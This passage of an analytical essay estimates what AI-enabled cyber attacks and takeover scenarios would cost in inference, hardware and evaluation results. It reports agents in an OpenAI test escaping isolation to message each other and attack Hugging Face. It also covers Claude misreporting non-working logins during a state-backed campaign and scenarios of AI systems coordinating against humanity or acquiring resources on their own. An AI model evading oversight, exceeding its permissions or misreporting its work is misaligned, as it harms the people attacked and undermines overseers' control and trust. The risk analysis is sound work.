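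AISI expects the cost per success to be high at very small budgets, where almost no attempts succeed, then to fall as budgets grow, and to rise again when runs continue long after the model has made a mistake it can't recover from. Its measurements on difficult tasks followed this pattern.

An attacker might conclude that short runs are always the better choice. Twenty-five of them cost as much as one long run. If each has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is

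$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.05 and *k* = 25, this comes to 72%, more than double the 30% for a single long run. If the calculation were right, long runs would waste money.

It goes wrong because 5% is an average over many tasks, some much harder than others. Here are three invented sets of 100 tasks, all with the same average.

| Chance of success in one short run | Average after one run | Average after 25 runs |
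|---|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 5% | 72% |
| 10% on 50 tasks, zero on the other 50 | 5% | 46% |
| 100% on 5 tasks, zero on the other 95 | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, repeated runs solve no additional tasks, because the model always solves the easy tasks the first time and never solves the others. The cost per success is $8 in every row, but no individual task in the second or third row has that cost. In the second row, for example, half the tasks cost $4 per success, and no number of short runs will solve the rest.

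Real collections of tasks are less tidy, and their success rates tend to shade gradually towards zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what happens then. On any single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as the formula above implies. But after many attempts, most of the remaining failures come from the hardest tasks, and the average failure rate falls much more slowly:

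$$\text{average failure rate after } k \text{ attempts} \approx A\,k^{-b}$$

The exponent *b* depends on how many tasks have a success rate close to zero. If the rates are spread evenly from zero upwards, *b* is 1, and doubling the attempts halves the failures. If very hard tasks are more common, *b* might be 0.3, and halving the failures takes ten times as many attempts. The researchers confirmed the pattern with small language models on 128 mathematics problems. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) also derives a power law from a mixture of easy and hard problems.

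Differences in difficulty between problems can also mislead evaluators about which model is more dangerous. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) compares two sets of success rates on three problems, one of 0.1%, 70% and 90% and the other of 5%, 10% and 25%. On a single attempt, the first set averages 53% and the second 13%. After 100 attempts, the first average rises to about 70%, because one problem is still unlikely to be solved, while the second exceeds 99%. An evaluator who allows one attempt would therefore underrate the model that is more useful to someone who can retry many times.

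Even several attempts may not be enough to tell a very hard task from an impossible one. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 77% chance of failing five times in a row. Many short runs might therefore have solved some of the tasks that AISI's models solved only with very large budgets, but other tasks probably needed a longer chain of steps than a short run allows.

### Knowing which attempt has worked

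All these calculations count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which is useful only to someone who can recognise the success. McFadyen and colleagues tested how much this matters by letting models submit one answer after another. In half the runs, the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved.

The difference was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro they added 16 points with it and 13 without. On the other three tests, the researchers found no statistically significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded.

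Even the results without feedback somewhat overstate performance, because a run counted as successful if any of its answers was right. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of the tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Parallel attempts can also leave the user unable to tell which answer is right. Splitting the tokens of one long run among ten shorter runs raised the success rate from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but a patient who receives ten different pieces of medical advice may not know which to follow. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, splitting raised the rate by only about three points, and only when the total budget was close to the maximum, because each run needed enough tokens to make progress. Newer models generally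 gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

The cyber results come only from runs in which the model learned when it had succeeded. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that this is often realistic, because an intruder usually knows whether an attempt to get in has worked. They set out to measure what an attacker could gain from a small, fixed budget without outside help. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model that is now old, mainly on 36 puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students.

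The model solved 58% of the puzzles on its first attempt. With eight hours of computing on one H100 chip, the researchers raised that rate by more than 40%, to above 81%. They tried giving the model more attempts and longer runs, training it further on its own successes, and automatically changing the software around it. The most effective method was having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure. The eight hours of computing cost less than $36 at the time and would cost about $19 at the November 2026 rental price given earlier.

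This is good evidence that a small budget can make a weak model noticeably better at easy puzzles, but not that $36 would enable a model that fails at professional work to succeed. The researchers found diminishing returns, and the model often got stuck repeating the same command.

The gain also depended on the attacker being able to start again. Wei and colleagues distinguish problems that an attacker can reset, such as a file on their own computer, from live systems that change in response to each attempt and may lock the attacker out. An attacker with only one chance at a live system has to improve the model beforehand on practice problems, which takes more computation.

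### Which attacks benefit

The second half of Ord's argument applies best to software, provided that the attacker can test it privately. The attacker needs only one success, can check each attempt easily and can start again as often as necessary. A weaker open-weight model given more computation may then match a stronger one, as DeepSeek nearly did on Cybench. The main limit is that some problems are beyond the model however much computation it uses.

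It is less clear that extra inference helps with advice, which is Ord's example. It costs very little, but longer reasoning can't reliably supply a fact the model never learned, and a user given ten answers may be unable to pick out the correct one. Of the five tests outside hacking, HealthBench is probably the closest to practical advice, and its scores stopped rising almost at once. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam did keep improving, so longer reasoning can help with some expert questions. But a grader can check that test's short answers immediately, whereas a person following laboratory instructions may wait weeks to find out whether they were right. The models had no internet access in either test, and searching for missing facts might help more than reasoning for longer. Extra inference therefore probably increases the danger from people seeking harmful advice less than Ord's example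 suggests, but medical questions are a weak proxy for questions about weapons.

For high-labour attacks, the cost of each success adds up. At the illustrative $33, an attacker who needs 10,000 successes would pay $330,000. If each success took a hundred times as much inference, the total would be $33 million. The first half of Ord's argument is strong here, but weaker if the attacker can choose among targets. A criminal who will take money from anybody can abandon each difficult victim after a short run and pay closer to $8 per success. A group that has to get into one particular network may need long runs, which may still fail.

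## Attacks that need many copies working for a long time

In a high-labour attack, the amount of work a model can do depends on how many copies run at once. The attacker's hardware limits that number:

$$\text{copies} = \frac{\text{tokens per second the hardware produces}}{\text{tokens per second each copy uses}}$$

### How many copies one server can run

A server with eight H200 chips can hold the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 in memory. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they reach 20% of that speed. The server then does 1.6 × 10^15 useful operations a second. At 10^11 operations per token, it produces about 16,000 tokens a second, enough for 320 copies at 50 tokens a second each. Each copy writes about 37 words a second, more than 50 times as fast as a person typing 40 words a minute, although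 much of the text would be reasoning and false starts.

Memory often lowers the number of copies a server can run. Once the server has loaded the 610 GB file, it has about 520 GB left for the copies' caches, or 1.6 GB for each of the 320. Llama 3.1 405B's cache takes up nearly 1 GB per 1,000 tokens, so at that rate each copy could hold only about 1,300 words. Newer models tend to store their caches more compactly. If Large 4 needed a tenth as much space as Llama, a copy with a 100,000-token history would need about 10 GB, and the server could hold about 50 such copies. The chips also have to read a copy's cache for every new token, so long histories slow the copies down even when the caches fit in memory.

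The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published figures from its own service that can be compared with the calculation above. For its V3 and R1 models, which have 37 billion active parameters, the calculation gives about 22,000 tokens a second. Each eight-chip server actually produced 14,800 while writing answers, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Others have since run the same models faster. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 tokens a second per server, and vLLM cites tests that reached 2,200 per H200 chip, or 17,600 per server. An estimate of 16,000 is therefore about right for a large, well-run service.

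Someone with a single server would probably get less. LMSYS used twelve servers, some only reading the incoming text and others writing the answers. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that a large mixture-of-experts model runs efficiently only across several servers, where each chip can hold a few of the experts and stay busy with them. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* also describe a trade-off between a system's total output and the speed each user gets, because a chip produces the most when it serves many users at once, and each user then gets slower output. DeepSeek's customers each received only 20 to 22 tokens a second.

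SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip industry, also measured how many tokens each chip handles when every user gets 50 tokens a second. In *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, the figure was 982 tokens a second for conversations with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The prices on the same page imply that this includes the input, so only about 109 of those tokens would be new text, enough for two copies per chip, or about 17 per server. This estimate is probably too low for copies on a long task, since they can keep most of their history in the cache instead of processing it again. On the older H100, which has the same processor but less memory, the figure in *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* falls to 74 tokens a second. R1's parameters alone would not fit in the memory of a server with eight H100s.

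The same server might therefore run between 17 and 320 copies, depending on how much text each one handles. If each task took a hundred times as much inference, as in Ord's example, 320 copies would do the work of about three.

### From one server to a data centre

A data centre with 100,000 H200 chips could hold 12,500 of these servers. The formula gives 4 million copies at 320 per server, or 625,000 if long histories limit each server to 50. The larger figure matches the "millions" Amodei expects, and he thinks each copy would work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

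SemiAnalysis lists a retail rental price of $2.05 an hour for an H200, or $16.40 for a server with eight. The table shows what a year of continuous use would cost at that price.

| Copies running at once | Annual rent at 320 copies per server | Annual rent at 50 copies per server |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | $144,000 | $1.0 million |
| 10,000 | $4.6 million | $29 million |
| 1 million | $450 million | $2.9 billion |

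Many businesses and some criminal groups could afford the cost in the first row. Almost no one except governments and very large companies could afford the cost in the last row, and even they would need a supplier with tens of thousands of available chips. The largest buyers can pay about 40% less than the retail price, but this does not much change who could afford each row.

### The case that the gravest harms need many copies

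Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity through numbers. He imagines that a system able to do any remote employee's work arrives around 2036, and assumes that training it takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal in number to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

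The same calculation for a model of today's type gives a smaller but still very large number of copies. If a developer trained a model with 10^27 operations and each copy needed as little computation to run as Mistral Large 4, the computation used for training would be enough to run about 6 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's figure is about 50 times higher because he assumes a thousand times as much computation for training but only 20 times as much per copy.

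In Karnofsky's essay, the attackers are AI systems, which he supposes have coordinated against humanity. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation over the internet. The arithmetic also applies to a person whose copies all obey, but someone with one server would have 16 copies, assuming each needs 10^14 operations a second.

Seizing control of a country is another harm that has always taken a lot of labour. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a report from the research group Forethought, points out that even dictators today rely on military personnel and civil servants. Those people can refuse to cooperate. The full report, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), considers what happens if AI systems better than the top human experts can do this work instead. A leader could then make an AI workforce loyal to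 one person, somebody could build secret loyalties into the systems, or a few people could gain exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup.

Forethought says the people most likely to attempt such a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the projects that build the most advanced AI. All of them have resources that downloading a model does not provide. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, says a tiny group could end up controlling the technology partly because the chips needed to develop a leading system already cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, describes an extreme version in which one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest systems, and about ten artificial minds decide almost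 everything.

Giving millions of people a cheap model adds few attackers capable of this kind of harm. Wide access might even reduce the danger, since exclusive access is one of the three risk factors. The exception is a government that already has soldiers, legal authority and data centres but no advanced AI company of its own. It could run an open-weight model on its own chips without asking a developer that might refuse.

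All of this applies only to harms in which the attacker has to outwork or replace many people. It doesn't establish that grave harms in general need many copies, because some, such as a contagious disease, spread by themselves.

### Fewer copies of a better model

A much more capable model might also need far fewer copies for the same attack. In some kinds of work, numbers are a poor substitute for skill. For example, a thousand average chess players who vote on each move are likely to lose to a grandmaster. Karnofsky accepts that an AI vastly more intelligent than people could do things no number of ordinary experts could, and he discusses human-level AI only to show that the danger doesn't depend on greater-than-human intelligence. The table of rents therefore applies to a given level of ability, and the user of a model that did the work of a hundred others would pay correspondingly less.

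In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 card could run, at human speed, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate assumes that people know how to build such a system and have spent a few years making it efficient.

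Byrnes treats the brain as an upper limit on the computation required. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, or connections between nerve cells, and he estimates that each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second. If one arithmetic operation can stand in for one signal, imitating the brain takes 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second, and the card can do 8.3 × 10^13. He thinks the real requirement could be perhaps a hundred times lower, because a programmer who understood how the brain learns would not have to simulate its cells. Similarly, a laptop multiplies two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes admits that he does not justify the factor of a hundred.

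It is less certain that the card has enough memory. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than 10 GB of information, which the card could read a hundred times a second. He later raised this limit to 100 GB, partly because of Kim Peek, a man who reportedly memorised thousands of books. The card has 24 GB of memory, so an amount near the new limit would not fit, but Byrnes still stands by his probabilities.

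One commenter on the essay objects that the card would have to fetch data from memory for nearly every operation, so it would take 100 cards to keep up with the brain. Another, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, assumes one byte per synapse and estimates that it would take about 960 data-centre chips, costing $24 million for the chips and perhaps $50 million in all. Byrnes replies that software need not copy the brain's wiring connection by connection. Nobody can settle this until somebody builds such a system. A thousand copies would cost $2 million in gaming cards if Byrnes is right, and about $50 billion in equipment if the engineer is right.

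In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes adds that large language models will never reach this level but a different kind of AI will. He expects that one gaming card will be enough to train it as well as run it, and that tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to do so. Monitoring giant data centres would then help governments only a little. He acknowledges that hugely profitable technologies seldom appear through a sudden breakthrough, and his main evidence that this one could is the human brain. The brain is good evidence that a general intelligence can run on 20 watts, but much weaker evidence that researchers will find an equally efficient method for ordinary chips, or find it soon. For the language models that people can download now, measured running costs are a better guide than the brain.

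### When the attacker's share of computing power matters

Even if an attacker can run hundreds of copies, other people can run far more. If the world had 10 million comparable chips (an invented figure), an attacker with eight would control less than a millionth of the total. Defenders could use some of the rest to find weaknesses first, detect fraud or trace the attacker.

Whether this protects anyone depends on the type of harm. In a contest, each side's work cancels some of the other's, and a simple model makes the attacker's chance of winning equal to their share of the effort:

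$$P(\text{attacker wins}) = \frac{a}{a+d}$$

Here *a* is the computing power the attacker uses and *d* is the amount the defenders use. If both sides double their computing power, the chance stays the same. Propaganda campaigns, trading on financial markets, and fraud against fraud detection all work roughly like this.

Other harms require a fixed amount of work, and once the attacker has done it, the defenders' greater resources can't undo it. Suppose designing a weapon takes 1,000 hours of computing on one server. Anybody who can pay for those hours has enough computing, whatever their share of the world's total. As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford it, even if each person's share shrinks.

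Byrnes thinks absolute ability is the right measure for engineered pandemics and the destruction of ecosystems. He accepts that a large cluster will always run better AI than a gaming computer, but doubts that its owners would use it to make the world resistant to small, careless actors. Attack may be easier than defence, or the owners may fail to coordinate or not try. He gives the example of capable people and powerful institutions failing to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. In a pandemic, defenders also have to manufacture vaccines and persuade people to take them, and more computing power speeds up only part of that work.

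The defenders' share of the computing power in a contest can also be much smaller than it looks, because only the computing power they use for defence counts. A data centre that recommends videos does not help defend a small hospital. If the attacker uses eight chips against that hospital and its defenders use one, then under the model, the attacker has an 89% chance of winning. But defenders can share some of their work. When one repairs a flaw in a common program, everyone who installs the repair benefits.

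Karnofsky considers a world in which people deliberately run few human-level systems and leave most computing power for other uses. He describes the result with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Anyone able to buy or rent the spare hardware could quickly run more of these systems than were already running.

Attacks that need many copies working for a long time usually give somebody time to notice and respond. An attacker with a small share of the available computing power is at a disadvantage in these attacks, provided that the victims or their suppliers use some of the rest for defence.

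### What an outsider would pay for 700 copies

An incident in July 2026 suggests that hundreds of copies can take part in one operation. OpenAI was running a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents, which are copies that act through software tools. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the site that hosts open-weight models. The first message dates from 8 July, the attack began on 11 July, and activity had dropped sharply by the end of 13 July.

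OpenAI provided the hardware the agents ran on, so they did not have to pay for it, but their computing budgets were limited. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that set up the message board handed its work to a successor with more resources as its own computing budget ran down. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, does not give the number of tokens each agent used, and OpenAI withheld some quantitative details, so the cost to an outsider has to be estimated with the copies formula.

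The following estimates assume an open-weight model about as expensive to run as Mistral Large 4, at the H200 rental price given above. They cover three days, roughly the length of the attack, and five days, the whole period on the message board.

| Copies per server | 700 copies for three days | 1,200 copies for five days |
|---|---|---|
| 320 (short histories) | 3 servers, $3,500 | 4 servers, $7,900 |
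| 50 (long histories) | 14 servers, $17,000 | 24 servers, $47,000 |
| 17 (SemiAnalysis test) | 42 servers, $50,000 | 71 servers, $140,000 |

As a cross-check, 700 copies writing 50 tokens a second for three days would produce about 9 billion tokens. At Mistral's price for Large 4, that output would cost $19,000, plus a charge for the text the copies read. A more capable model could cost many times as much. METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI just to investigate the incident.

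These sums would pay for the same number of copies, but not necessarily the same result. OpenAI's agents included a highly persistent internal model that nobody outside the company can download, and nobody knows how many of the 700 the attack needed. But if an open-weight model were good enough, most organised groups and some individuals could afford to run several hundred copies for a few days.

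A sustained campaign costs more, and the attacker might hope the copies would earn enough to cover their own costs. Each copy costs about 5 cents an hour to run at 320 copies per server, and less than a dollar an hour at 17 per server. Karnofsky expects that human-level copies could earn enough to rent more hardware, and that systems acting without a human owner could recruit people to sign the contracts for them. AISI has found that models have improved at some of the tasks involved in acquiring resources on their own.

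Honest work would probably not support such rapid growth for long. Anyone can download the same open-weight model and rent the same chips, so competition would push the price of the model's work towards the cost of running it. Crime may pay better, but its victims complain. Growth also takes time. A group that started with three servers and doubled them every month would need ten months to reach 3,000, enough for about a million copies with short histories. It would also have to keep finding suppliers willing to rent it more chips.

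## Cyber attacks: access, knowledge of the target and active defenders

Someone who can afford several hundred copies of a capable model still needs a system to attack, and most systems would not cause a catastrophe if they failed. Causing a catastrophe also takes more than breaking into a network. An intruder could copy a water company's customer list without affecting the water. To harm the customers, the intruder would have to reach the treatment equipment, understand it well enough to make it fail, and keep the engineers from noticing until it was too late to prevent the harm.

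The table shows what each task requires besides the model.

| Requirement | To break in | To cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A way in | One weak point anywhere in the network | Access to the part that controls something important, which may be separate from the office computers |
| Knowledge of the installation | A rough idea of how the network is arranged, which an intruder can pick up inside | An understanding of the equipment, its safety systems and the staff's fallback procedures |
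| Time undetected | Hours or days | Often months |
| A target whose failure spreads | Not needed | A system that many people depend on, or software that passes from one victim to the next |

A full cyber operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes a way to score the difficulty of such operations. Irregular counts six skills: finding flaws in software, turning them into working attacks, gathering information, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning the whole operation. Models are already so good at the first two that many tests of these skills are becoming too easy. Irregular leaves out of the score anything that requires a person near the target, because AI systems can't do it, but acknowledges that physical presence can decide whether an operation succeeds.

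### Novices with chatbots and novices with agents

Until recently, there was good evidence that a chatbot did not turn a beginner into a hacker. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted hacking challenges, half with leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half without AI. The challenges formed three complete attacks of increasing difficulty.

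Access to AI made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates. On the easiest attack, it raised the rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical experience. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Half of the participants who had AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times.

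A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each group had 40 novices and AI raised their completion rate from 20% to 38%. The margin of error on that 18-point gain would be nearly 20 points, so the researchers couldn't rule out chance. The failures on the harder attacks are more informative, because they show that even people with a chatbot and eight hours could not complete them.

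That barrier did not last long. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer by themselves. Using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a program hung.

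The models were newer than those in the trial, but the person's job had also changed. A novice with a chatbot has to understand each answer, carry it out and describe what went wrong, while an agent reads the error message and tries something else. The participants' difficulties had probably hidden some of what the 2025 models could do. The two studies don't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from removing the person.

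The $20 figure may be slightly too low for a fresh target, because one model saved time and money by using progress that another had left on the system. Sperisen and colleagues also warn that an organisation that only partly cleans up after a break-in may make the next one easier. They think it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". The retest supports this for systems with known flaws and no defenders. The researchers say that future tests need people or programs that detect the attack and fight back.

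### Taking over a simulated company

The RAND challenges were much shorter than most serious attacks. AISI has built simulated company networks to test whether models can carry out longer attacks. In one of these, The Last Ones, an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners, became the first model to complete all 32. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

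Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other network, Cooling Tower. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the task there as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck among the ordinary computers, so its failure gives little evidence about whether it can attack industrial equipment. A month later AISI tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is clearer evidence of progress because no model had finished that network before.

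AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the models were still improving at that limit. An attempt of that length cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Even if an attempt with Mythos Preview cost ten times as much as one with Opus, each success would cost about $2,800 at a 30% success rate. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, and open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones.

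But AISI had given the models much of what a real attacker has to obtain. Every attempt began inside the network, which had no defenders or defensive software, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Nobody outside the simulated company depended on it. The results therefore measure how likely a model is to take over an undefended network once inside, which is only part of what an attacker would have to do to cause a catastrophe.

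AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, that removes some of these advantages. Zero Energy has stronger protections than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that with their safeguards against hacking switched off, these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

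Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, which would still be very high. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at 15.4 hours, 73 million tokens and $168. A single copy of the model could therefore complete the attack in less than a day, so a shortage of computing power would hardly protect a network like the simulated one.

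The test still made the attack easier in some ways. A mistake in the setup let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block, although they had no logins. Zero Energy ran software that looks for attacks automatically, but no person or AI system responded to what it found. AISI plans to test separately whether models can get in from outside and what they can do once inside.

The simulation also lacked employees whom an attacker could deceive and the forgotten old machines that make many real networks easy to enter. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some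 British company networks on their own. But he warns that the test doesn't show that a model can reliably breach any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

### When somebody is watching

A long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. If each step has a probability *q* of alerting somebody who then stops the attack, the chance of finishing *n* steps is

$$P(\text{finishes undetected}) = (1-q)^n$$

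If an attack has 32 steps and a 3% chance of detection at each one, the attacker has a 38% chance of finishing. Raising the chance of detection to 10% per step reduces this to 3%. A fairly small improvement in monitoring can therefore defeat most attempts, even if the attacker's skill stays the same.

The steps of a real attack are not independent in this way. A company where nobody reads the alerts will probably miss all 32 steps, while a good team may catch the first careless one. Defenders also have to respond quickly. A 15-hour attack that starts on Friday evening is over by Saturday morning, so an alert that staff read on Monday helps only with repairs.

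Irregular's scoring system also allows for the difficulty of staying hidden. It scores each skill that a step requires, usually from 0 to 10, and combines the scores *c* of *n* skills like this:

$$\text{step score} = \ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{c_i} - (n-1)\right)$$

A step that scores 3.0 for exploiting a flaw and 1.9 for staying hidden scores 3.2 overall. If both skills score 3.0, the result is 3.7. The hardest skill mostly determines the score, so modest defences barely raise it. The score is a reasonable measure of the expertise a step demands, but it doesn't measure the risk of getting caught, which builds up over a long operation even when each step is easy.

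Some evidence suggests that models have improved less at hiding than at other parts of an attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 59% of its attempts at long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In shorter tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. The short tests had only 22 challenges in total, covering evasion and two other skills, so Irregular could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

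Only a few tests have included an active defender. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders. Without defenders, AI attackers succeeded in 41 to 100% of attempts, depending on the scenario. Alias Robotics' *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026), a press release that apparently describes the same research, says active AI defence cut the attackers' success from 100% to 0%. Alias Robotics sells this kind of defence, and it claims complete prevention only in "multiple configurations", which suggests that some attacks succeeded in others. Even so, the experiments show that an attacker's success on an undefended network is a poor guide to its success on the same network with an active defender.

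Other defences have failed. The consultancy Booz Allen, which sells cyber security services, tested nine American and nine Chinese models on a defended network. Only Claude Mythos got from first access to full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Each model worked without the supporting software that an attacker would normally add, and Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) warns that testing models alone understates the risk. Nobody has shown which ordinary companies have defences good enough to stop the newest models.

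### The dispute over Mythos

Anthropic called Mythos Preview a leap in hacking ability. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests, and that its release had not caused a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes between finding flaws in software and building working attacks from known flaws, which the argument had mixed together.

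Epoch AI largely agrees with Anthropic on building attacks. It combined about fifteen tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

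The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws that twenty-one organisations reported in their software rose after Mythos Preview appeared, to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, had already searched it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

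Irregular later tested GPT-6 Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra met 86 of 226 objectives, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in a widely deployed database and in mobile phones. Neither model met any of the hardest objectives. So models can find new flaws in widely used software, but curl's experience suggests that repeated searches leave fewer flaws for an attacker to find.

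The lack of a disaster after GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence that such models are harmless. OpenAI had put safeguards on the model, and many attackers may have wanted money or secrets rather than destruction. Epoch AI concludes that the models' abilities are real and that, if they became widely available, organisations would have to fix security flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

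Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. In an invented example, attackers used to need 20 days to turn that information into a working attack, and a company installed patches after 30 days, so it was exposed for ten days. If a model cuts the attackers' time to one day, the same company is exposed for 29 days, but it can reduce this to one day by installing patches within two days. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days. Many will find this difficult, because a hasty patch can break something else and some old equipment can't be patched at all.

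Defenders can also use the models to search their own systems for flaws before an attacker does. AISI spent two weeks doing this on a test copy of its research platform and found several problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. But this only reduces the risk if the organisation then fixes the flaws.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into only a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation.

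If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. But in this campaign the human share included choosing the targets, building the system that directed Claude, and approving the most serious steps. Claude also made mistakes that people had to catch, such as claiming to have found logins that didn't work. The campaign is therefore better evidence that AI can multiply skilled attackers' output than that it can replace them. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account.

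Anthropic could close the hackers' accounts because the hackers used a hosted model rather than an open-weight one. AISI's later results suggest that a newer model would need less help after breaking in, and METR's account of the Hugging Face incident shows that agents can attack a real company without being told to. Neither finding means that stealing documents would cause a catastrophe, but an intruder who quietly broke in to spy may be able to use the same access for sabotage.

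### Two attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid

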